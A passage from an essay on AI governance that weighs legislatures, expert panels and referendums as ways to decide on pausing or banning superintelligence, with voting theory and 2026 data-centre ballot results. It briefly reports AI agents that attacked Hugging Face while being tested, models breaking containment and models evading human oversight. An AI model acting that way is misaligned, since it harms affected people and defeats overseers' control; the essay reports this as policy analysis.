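These powers come closer to a real veto than anything in Washington, but they apply only to the European market. A company that trains a model in Texas and uses it only in its offices there sells nothing in Europe, and the Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so a power to withdraw products from sale would have done little to prevent that attack. The power might do more indirectly, because a developer that expects to lose the European market has less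 reason to pay for training.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek an international ban. Within days, Miotti writes, more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties had called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it. They appealed to him because British bills introduced from outside the government seldom become law without its help.

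Miotti calls the text "ControlAI's UK bill", and his group has also given American congressional offices its own draft bill. So a small campaign group has done much of the framing, the first of the five powers. It is normal for campaigners and industry lobbyists to draft bills, and Parliament can amend or reject the text. But this bill was written to prohibit superintelligence, so a member of the public who wanted a temporary pause or a licensing system would not find either option in it.

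### Who would hold power under the Sanders–Casar bill?

Sources disagree about when Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but 23 September is the better date. MeriTalk and Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) give 3 September. However, the sponsors' press release of that day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the bill "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) observed that nobody had yet seen the full text. A second release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says they introduced the bill on 23 September, the day they unveiled the text. The later date also supports Miotti's claim that Sobel's bill was the first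 of its kind in the world, which would be false if the Americans had introduced theirs on 3 September.

The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence between the two announcements. Sanders and Casar's early summary included systems that match human performance across most domains, but the later release covers only those that exceed it. A system exactly as capable as people would have fallen under the permanent ban in the first version. In the second, it would face the temporary pause and then regulation, unless it could also overthrow a government. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans certain warning signs, including a system's ability to deceive humans, help design nuclear or biological weapons, or modify its own functions. Whoever enforces the ban would have a good deal of discretion, because they would have to decide how much deception is too much.

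Under the bill, the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the safety rules, according to Roll Call, although Sanders said that "the most knowledgeable scientists in our country" would develop them. The expert board could only advise, not issue a rule, approve a system or end the pause. Companies would submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and would need its approval before releasing one. Stan adds that any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department.

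| Power | United States today | Under the Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Company managers | Congress sets the ban and the threshold; the department writes the rules |
| Supplying the evidence | Companies, and any evaluators they admit | Companies file plans; the department monitors systems; the expert board advises |
| Choosing | Company managers | The department |
| Blocking | Company boards | The department, by refusing a charter or approval |
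| Carrying out | Companies | The department, and courts where it alleges a crime |

The bill would therefore move power from several companies to one department. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison if convicted, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. These penalties could help the department restrain a reckless company, but it could also favour a compliant one, because it would both write the rules and decide who had met them.

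The end of the pause depends on the department's staffing and rules, so the president would have great influence over it. Under the Constitution, the president nominates the heads of cabinet departments and can dismiss them. A president who disliked the pause could quickly appoint people willing to write lenient rules, while one who wanted it to last could leave posts empty. The Senate could also keep posts empty by refusing to confirm nominees.

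Sanders had taken a different approach in March, when he introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. The moratorium would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates" it, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Congress would keep the decision, so no official could end the halt by writing weak rules. But a minority able to obstruct legislation could keep the halt in place for years after most members wanted to lift it.

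### What the November elections changed

The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and its sponsors said it should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers. Democrats won both on 3 November and take control in January 2027. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) gives them at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs.

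With a majority, Democratic leaders can decide which House bills come to a vote, which matters because inaction has favoured the companies. ExecutiveGov reports that in September ten House members from both parties had to ask the leadership to speed up pending AI bills. From January the same request would go to Democrats, with Hakeem Jeffries in line to become Speaker.

Passing a law against the president's wishes is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a bill by refusing to end debate, so 54 Democrats would need six Republicans. If Trump then vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 13 other senators and about 35 other representatives. Axadle's *Democrats win the US House, taking full control of Congress* reports that Trump promised to veto whatever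 legislation Democrats passed. Axadle is an obscure outlet, but a veto of this bill would fit what he said at the United Nations.

Not every Democrat would support the bill either. Mesa describes a new group of members ranging from democratic socialists to moderates who won in states Trump had carried, with each side claiming the victory. Some people who worry about superintelligence are also wary of the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

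In Coleman's terms, the elections gave Democrats far more power to prevent action than to take it. Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026) reports that from January they can block parts of Trump's programme, hold up his appointments and investigate his administration. Blocking does little for supporters of a pause, since training continues if Congress does nothing, but investigations may be more useful to them. A congressional committee can also summon company executives and demand documents, such as OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, without 60 votes in the Senate or the president's signature.

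## Should experts decide?

AI companies decide consequential AI questions today partly because they know their own systems best. Independent scientists could judge the same evidence with no product to sell. In 2026 the United Nations and the European Union each appointed a panel of such scientists, but neither panel can stop a training run.

### Advising, triggering and deciding

Expert panels differ greatly in what follows from their findings. Most only advise, like the expert board in the Sanders–Casar bill.

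A panel can have more power than this without making the decision itself. In England, the health secretary may ask the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation whether to start a national vaccination programme. If the committee responds by recommending one, and it is cost-effective, regulations from 2009 oblige the minister to provide it as far as is reasonably practicable.

Few expert panels make the final decision themselves. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee does, and its nine members set the interest rate by majority vote. Elected politicians set the inflation target, currently 2%, and the committee's specialists decide how to meet it. Everyone can see how well the committee is doing because statisticians publish the inflation rate every month.

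A legislature could set up a panel for frontier AI in the same way. It might cap the yearly risk of losing control of a system at, say, one in 100,000, and let the panel decide whether a developer had met that limit. But nobody can publish a monthly figure for this risk, so the legislature would have little to judge the panel by.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

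The consensus broke down when the Assembly had to approve the members. It appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports. Ukraine, which abstained, saw a conflict of interest in an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The American delegate said her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, and called the selection "nontransparent", the Inquirer reports.

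The first American complaint, about ceding authority to the panel, does not apply because the panel has none. The second is stronger. Three UN bodies reviewed the 2,600 candidates, and the published criteria were expertise, a mix of disciplines, geography and gender. The reviewers had wide discretion in applying all of these to so many people, and most of the choosing was over before any government voted.

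The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, warns that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The panel's reports may not cover military AI and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it could not recommend for or against a pause. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists it may be too late. The panel found little evidence on how well existing rules work in practice, so its report will be of little help to a government that wants to know whether a pause would reduce the risk.

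It is hard to describe a problem for governments without hinting at what they should do. The members called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. That is close to a recommendation, and it favours the organisation that appointed them. Secretary-General António Guterres went further when he presented the findings, and on the UN's website he urged leaders to act "together, and without delay".

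Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, defends this kind of body in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). She argues that lasting international action needs a shared scientific foundation, and points to aviation, where common global rules contributed to a sharp fall in accidents. The comparison supports a panel that collects evidence, but it is weaker for the worst AI risks because aviation regulators learned much of what they know by investigating crashes.

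### Europe's qualified alerts

The EU's panel has 60 members, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. Unlike the UN's panel, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk to the EU or meets the legal test for systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which has to set out the facts and the reasons.

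The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's preamble, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". But the binding text, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. An alert therefore obliges officials to consider the matter but not to act, which makes it stronger than ordinary advice and much weaker than an English vaccine recommendation.

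The panel may not have issued any alerts yet. The European Commission mentions none on its main page about the panel or in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, its account of the meeting on 23 November. This is weak evidence, since an alert could be confidential. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on alerts for a year, until its full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for ten of those twelve months.

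So far the panel has had more influence over what evidence the AI Office collects. The office sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. After a special meeting in October on loss of control, panel members contributed questions to further requests, which asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had broken containment. But the panel cannot itself demand documents from a company. A third of its members, or 20 people if all seats are filled, can ask the AI Office to do so, and the office may refuse.

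### Does knowledge give anyone the right to decide?

Supporters of stronger panels can draw on the case for epistocracy, rule by those who know most about the matter. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that jurors wrong a defendant, even a guilty one, if they convict him without understanding the evidence, because they use their power over his life incompetently. Voters also have power over other people, and Brennan cites decades of surveys in which many did not know basic political facts. He concludes that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions when the stakes are high.

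One of his proposals is an epistocratic veto. An elected legislature would still make the laws, but a council of people who had passed a competence test could strike them down. The council might block a pause that legislators had passed because they misread the evidence. Like any veto, it would favour leaving the law as it is.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but he denies that this gives them authority. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but that does not entitle her to perform it against his will. In Estlund's view, a claim to rule needs a justification that could be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who the wise are. The educated may also share biases that cancel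 out the benefits of their education, even if nobody can yet identify them.

AI experts tend to be more optimistic about AI than the public. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected this. These figures suggest that a panel's verdict could change with its membership even if its technical knowledge stayed the same, though they don't show who is right.

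Brennan replies that he claims only that incompetent people have no right to rule, not that experts deserve to. He asks why being a majority should confer authority if knowledge does not. Estlund answers that a democratic procedure ranks no citizen above another, so nobody can reject it as an insult to their judgment, provided it performs better than chance. Brennan has a good argument against an uninformed vote on halting AI, but he gives no neutral way to choose between rival experts. The doctor's patient also bears most of the consequences of refusing treatment, whereas a country that refuses to pause AI, or insists on pausing it, imposes consequences on others. Somebody therefore has to have authority over people who disagree.

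Technical knowledge of AI also can't settle how much danger to accept, because that is a question of values. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes that the public define values and priorities and that experts provide the technical implementation. The Bank of England works roughly this way. In AI, however, value judgments are harder to separate from technical decisions, as Scher and colleagues' choice of a compute limit showed.

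Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, object to "expertocracy", in which technical experts decide and consult everyone else only for show. They would include seven kinds of expertise, among them the experience of communities that AI has harmed, and would give these groups formal power over high-risk systems, including vetoes. They admit it is unclear how to identify people who can legitimately speak for a community. A panel could more easily add specialists in nuclear or drug safety, who are used to weighing risks against benefits. Their judgment would probably be more careful than a computer scientist's, but they would still be deciding how much danger other people should accept.

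### How far do experts disagree?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 80 specialists in AI and other dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants first made forecasts alone and discussed them within their own group. They then worked in teams drawn from both groups, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers offered rewards for good forecasts and persuasive explanations.

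*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

With a gap this large, choosing the panel could in effect decide the policy. Suppose a pause in training would halve the risk, and a government will pause only if this lowers the risk by more than one percentage point. The specialists' estimate implies a reduction of 1.5 points, so the government should pause, while the superforecasters' estimate implies a reduction of 0.19 points, so training should continue.

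The specialists knew the subject, but about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, so they were not a typical sample of researchers. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions about the next few months or years. In 2025 the institute compared the early forecasts with events and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. People's accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to how much danger they saw in the long run, so these results can't be used to choose between the two groups' estimates of extinction risk.

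The institute's newer panel shows more agreement, but on the different question of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has separately warned that, judging by recent test results, the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even if a panel agreed on a date, it could be wrong, and its members might still disagree just as much about the danger.

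### A board that changed its mind

The United States has already had to decide whether to halt a dangerous line of research. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The virus had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

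The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read the papers before publication. Late in 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could only advise, but both journals delayed publication. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such experiments. The pause eventually lasted a year.

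In March the board met again to consider revised papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The members had learned that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than many had thought, and officials had told them there was no workable way to share the details only with approved scientists. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his paper back to *Science*. Both papers appeared by June.

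Most of the board said they had changed their advice because the evidence had changed, as a panel should. Michael Osterholm, a member who disagreed, wrote to the NIH that officials had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers to produce the result. Some of the briefing was secret, so outsiders can't fully judge his complaint. But the NIH had paid for the research, ran the board's secretariat and helped to set the agenda, which gave it a lot of influence over a body meant to give independent advice.

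A longer pause came in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked the board what should replace the pause. That summer the NIH had dismissed eleven of the board's longest-serving members. In 2016 the board recommended an extra review for the riskiest proposals, and the government ended the pause in December 2017 when it adopted such a review. Politicians chose to pause, and experts helped write the conditions for resuming. Because the pause worked by withholding federal funding, it would have had little effect on a company that used its own money, as AI developers do.

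### Asilomar, 1975

Biologists once restrained their own field without waiting for a government. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume in laboratories whose safeguards matched the estimated danger, and that nobody should yet attempt the riskiest experiments. In 1976 the NIH turned their conclusions into rules for the research it funded.

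No disaster followed, and the NIH relaxed the rules within a few years. Scientists often cite this as a success for self-government, though the outcome would have been the same if the experiments had been harmless all along. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

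The biologists had advantages that AI developers lack. Most of them relied on public grants, so the NIH could enforce their agreement, and few had money at stake in 1975. A laboratory that waited seven months for the meeting risked losing credit for a discovery, but an AI company could lose its customers and investors over a delay that long.

### Who picks the experts, and what do they see?

The EU bars members of its panel from working for or having a contract with a model provider during their term. The UN requires members of its panel to disclose conflicts of interest but excludes only its own employees, and some members come from the private sector. The European rule is safer for a body that might have to issue an alert about a particular company. But it can exclude people who have recently trained frontier models, and they are the most likely to notice what a developer has left out.

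Former employees of AI companies are a reasonable compromise. Miles Brundage, a member of the European panel, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Old colleagues or shares in the company can still influence a former employee's judgment, so declarations of interest need to cover these as well as current jobs. The Commission publishes the panel members' declarations.

Few people are suitable for this work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the European one. The Irish Times (2026) reports that the Commission has hired METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to help it spot models evading human oversight. The European panel includes Hjalmar Wijk, the lead author of a METR study. None of this suggests that anyone has behaved improperly. But if the two panels and the Commission's contractors reach the same conclusion, their agreement is less reassuring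 than three separate confirmations would be. The jury theorem, the mathematical argument that many judges outperform one, requires them to judge independently.

Even independent experts need evidence to examine. The UN panel's task is to synthesise existing research, so it depends on what companies and academics publish. Developers probably don't publish their most worrying results, at least at first. A panel asked to decide whether to call a halt would need the right to inspect unpublished tests and to run its own, without permission from the developer or a ministry.

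### Whom does the public trust?

In a survey cited by Rose, Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with AI safeguards. In Pew's 2025 survey, 62% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. The experts Pew surveyed were nearly as doubtful, at 53% and 55%.

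The preference is less clear when polls name actual institutions. In a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, 50% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest, but 49% said the same of the military. "Independent expert" is a flattering description, but the members of a real panel would have names and nationalities, and a government would have appointed them. These details can quickly matter, as the American objections to the UN panel show.

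Even people who trust scientists may not want them to decide. Pew found in 2024 that 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Only 51% wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates, while 48% thought they should establish the facts and stay out of those debates. These results support giving experts a large role in supplying evidence, but are much less informative about whether to let them order a halt.

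### Who holds the five powers?

| Power | UN panel | EU panel | Biosecurity board, 2011–12 | Asilomar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | General Assembly; the panel picks topics for extra briefs | EU law and the AI Office | US officials | The scientists who organised it |
| Supplying the evidence | Published research | Companies, when the AI Office asks them | The flu researchers and US officials | The scientists present |
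| Choosing | Governments | European Commission | The journals | The scientists present, then the NIH |
| Blocking | Governments | European Commission, by not acting on an alert | The Dutch government, through its export licence | The NIH, by refusing funds |
| Carrying out | Governments | European Commission | The journals | Laboratories and the NIH |

The experts held most of the powers only at Asilomar, where they were regulating themselves. The three official panels could influence a decision that others framed and made. If a law gave such a panel the final decision on a safety test, AI companies would lose the choice they now have, and much of it would pass to whoever appointed the panel. Members of the European panel serve two-year terms and may be reappointed, so those who hope to stay have a reason not to embarrass the Commission. The General Assembly can reconsider the UN panel's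 whole mandate in 2027.

Longer terms without reappointment would weaken that hold, as would dividing appointments between several institutions. Neither reform would give the public much recourse if people accepted the panel's estimate of the danger but wanted to take more or less risk than the panel would. Citizens could remove the politicians who appointed the experts, but the experts might stay in office for years, and a decision to resume training could take effect the next day.

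## Should the public decide by majority vote?

A referendum would let citizens rather than an expert panel decide how much danger from AI to accept. Supporters of majority voting usually argue that it is the fairest way to choose between two options and that large groups tend to judge well. Mathematicians have stated both claims precisely, which makes it easier to see when they fail.

### A fair rule for two options

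In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May set out four conditions for a fair choice between two options, such as pausing AI development or continuing it. A rule should always give a result, even if the result is a tie. It should treat voters alike, so that nothing changes if two people swap ballots. It should treat the options alike, so that neither needs more votes to win than the other. And if the options are tied and one voter switches to supporting a pause, the pause should win. May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

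Anyone who prefers a different rule to majority vote has to give up at least one of the conditions in May's theorem. If a pause needs two thirds of the votes, 34% of voters can keep training going, so the rule favours continuing. A country might have good reason to favour a pause instead, since some AI disasters would be permanent. It could require two thirds to continue training, but then a minority could impose a pause. May's theorem doesn't show which side, if either, deserves the advantage, and a fair rule can still produce bad decisions.

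### When a crowd judges better than one person

The argument that large groups judge well goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that one of two answers is correct and that an odd number of voters, *n*, each pick it with probability *p*, independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*.

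C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. Each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum adds these chances for every *k* that is a majority.

If 101 voters are each right with probability 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right about 99.9% of the time. But if each voter is right with probability 0.45, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and a larger electorate does even worse. Nobody knows whether the average voter's probability of being right is above or below 0.5 on the question of whether a pause would make a disaster less likely.

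The voters must also make their mistakes independently, which they don't do when they rely on the same information. Suppose everyone reads the results of the same safety test, published by a developer. In four cases out of five the test is sound, and each voter is right with probability 0.60. In the fifth it is misleading, and the probability falls to 0.35. The average is still 0.55, but a majority of 101 voters is now right only about 78% of the time. Adding millions of voters can't raise this above 80%, because most of them will be wrong whenever the test is misleading. Better evidence, or evidence from several independent sources, would help more than a higher turnout.

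Condorcet's theorem also applies only where there is a correct answer. It can support a public vote on whether a pause would reduce the risk, but not on how much medical progress to give up for a safer future.

### Continue, pause or ban

With three options, majority voting can fail to produce a winner at all. Suppose the voters fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
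|---|---|---|---|
| A | Continue | Pause | Ban |
| B | Pause | Ban | Continue |
| C | Ban | Continue | Pause |

Group C's members might rank a pause last because they believe companies would leap ahead when it ended, which would make it worse than steady progress. Groups A and C prefer continuing to pausing, groups A and B prefer a pause to a ban, and groups B and C prefer a ban to continuing. Each option therefore loses to another by two to one, and the majority's preferences form a circle.

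A parliament would normally take such options two at a time, and then the order of the votes decides the result.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue or pause | Continue | Continue or ban | Ban |
| Pause or ban | Pause | Pause or continue | Continue |
| Ban or continue | Ban | Ban or pause | Pause |

Whichever option enters last wins, so a chairman who knows the three rankings can get any result he likes. Voters might anticipate this and vote tactically. In the top row, group A could vote for a pause in the first round to keep the ban from winning, and the pause would then win the second round too. But even if every group votes tactically, the three orders still lead to three different results.

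Cycles are probably uncommon. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that they can't occur if the options lie along a line, here from least to most restraint, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other, then beats every alternative. Group C breaks Black's condition by ranking the middle option last. Gerry Mackie, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), re-examined the best-known claims of historical cycles and found that nearly all of the claims rested on mistakes.

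Other ways of counting votes have problems too. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet four modest conditions. The method must give a consistent group ranking whatever the voters' rankings are. If everyone prefers a pause to a ban, the group must too. How the group ranks a pause against a ban must not depend on what people think of continuing. And no single voter may always get their way. Majority voting fails the first condition when there is a cycle. A points system fails the third, because adding an option that has no chance of winning can change which of the other two wins. Many sets of preferences cause no trouble, but whoever chooses the voting method or the list of options may sometimes determine the winner.

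### The advantage of writing the question

Most referendums offer only two options, so cycles can't arise, but whoever writes the question has a different advantage. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied officials who want to spend as much as possible and ask voters to approve a school budget. Voters can accept the proposal or reject it, in which case spending falls to a level fixed by law.

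The same reasoning applies to AI. On a scale of restraint from 0 (no limits on training) to 10 (a permanent ban), suppose the median voter wants 4 and voters dislike too little restraint as much as too much. If the default is 0, the median voter finds 0 and 8 equally bad, since both are four points away. A proposer who wants 10 can therefore offer slightly less than 8 and win. In general, if the median voter wants *m* and the default *d* is below *m*, the proposer can get almost 2*m* − *d*.

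| Default if voters say no | Most restraint the proposer can obtain |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 8 |
| 2 | Almost 6 |
| 4 | 4 (no gain) |
| 6 | 6 (no gain) |

Voters would have preferred 4 in every case, but nobody offered it to them. The worse the default is for voters, the further from 4 the proposer can move the result. Once a majority has voted a restraint of nearly 8 into law, it becomes the new default, and a proposer who wants no limits can use the same method to win a majority for lowering it almost to 0.

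Oregon provided a test in 1987, when it guaranteed school districts at least the previous year's spending if voters rejected a budget. Before that, a rejection left many districts with little or nothing to spend. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" made officials much less able to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. A country that wanted a fair vote on halting AI could similarly adopt a moderate interim limit first, so that a no vote would not leave it without any rules.

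In the model, only one party can make proposals. That party's advantage shrinks if campaigners can put rival questions on the ballot, as they can in Switzerland.

### Nuclear power and modified crops

Austria held a referendum in November 1978 on its first nuclear power station, which was already complete at Zwentendorf, near Vienna. Parliament had passed a law in June allowing the plant to start up, and voters rejected it with 50.5% against, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. He stayed in office and won a general election the following year with an increased majority.

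The plant never opened. In December 1978 parliament banned all nuclear power generation, although the referendum had been about only one plant. The referendum still let Austrians reject their government's technology policy while keeping the government, which a general election would not have allowed.

Swiss voters faced a choice similar to the one between a pause and a ban. In September 1990, four years after the Chernobyl accident, they voted on two separate proposals. A ten-year moratorium on licensing new nuclear reactors passed with 54.5% of the vote, while a proposal to phase out nuclear power completely failed with 47.1%. Separate votes let people who wanted a pause support one without accepting a ban. The existing reactors kept running, and the moratorium had little effect on the industry because the last serious project for a new reactor had collapsed in 1988. The moratorium ended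 on schedule. In 2003, 58.4% of voters rejected an extension, but in 2017, 58.2% accepted an energy law that forbids new nuclear plants.

In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters, with majorities in every canton, approved a five-year ban on genetically modified plants and animals in Swiss farming. Research and imports of modified food could continue. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment from modified crops. Parliament still prolonged the ban, though some politicians presumably had other reasons, such as the marketing value of farming without modified crops. By 2021 it had extended the ban four times without another popular vote, so the people who approved the original ban had little say over the fifteen years of extensions.

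Governments could enforce all these votes because they could see the reactors or fields and controlled the land. A government would find it harder to enforce a vote against AI training that can take place abroad.

### The data-centre votes of November 2026

Americans voted on the data centres that AI runs in at the 2026 midterm elections. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, 40 of which went in favour of new limits or requirements. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to add a review for large industrial projects. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports 47 decided measures for the whole year, using figures from the election site Ballotpedia.

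About half of the data centre ballot measures were in Ohio. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists the unofficial results. Voters in Trenton banned data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, with 80% in favour, and voters in Urbana set the limit at 7.5 megawatts, with 77% in favour. Grove City's measure only required a citywide vote on large projects, and it passed more narrowly, with 54.6%. Voters in Piqua removed three commissioners, each by at least 70%, a year after the city had approved a data centre for Meta.

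The industry and its allies lost these votes despite their spending. In Trenton, a group of neighbours collected the signatures, while the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the developer Prologis helped fund the campaign against the ban, according to WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, but the figure comes from a campaign group and deserves caution.

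Getting a question onto the ballot was often harder than winning the vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* records that a clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that voters could not challenge a tax incentive for a data centre. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed a disputed ordinance instead of holding a referendum, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting. Campaigners for a statewide ban in Ohio had about 150,000 signatures by mid-November. WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports that they will probably need more than 459,000, because the requirement rises with turnout in the governor's race, which was unusually high this year.

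The results will probably affect future projects more than current ones, because state laws often protect a developer that already has its permits. In Urbana a developer is suing over earlier restrictions, and the city could owe more than $100 million in damages if it keeps contesting the suit and loses, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that over 300 local bans nationwide have delayed only three developments. National Law Review's lawyers expect owners of existing data centres to face less competition and perhaps to charge higher rents.

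*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) describes votes like these as decisions about permits and who pays the costs. That seems right, and the results should not be read as a vote on frontier AI. Voters complained mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and secretive officials. A 25-megawatt limit applies equally to a building that streams films and one that trains a language model, and a company turned away from Trenton can build in another town. Someone could consistently vote against a local data centre and for faster AI research. Angela Huffman, who campaigned against a project in Upper Sandusky, told reporters that she does not oppose artificial intelligence, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

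The towns were not a representative sample either, since many voted only after residents had organised against a project. Ohio's 11 proposed bans passed with an average of about 73% of the vote, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. In a statewide October poll cited in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), 57% supported legal restrictions on large data centres.

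### Would the polls survive a campaign?

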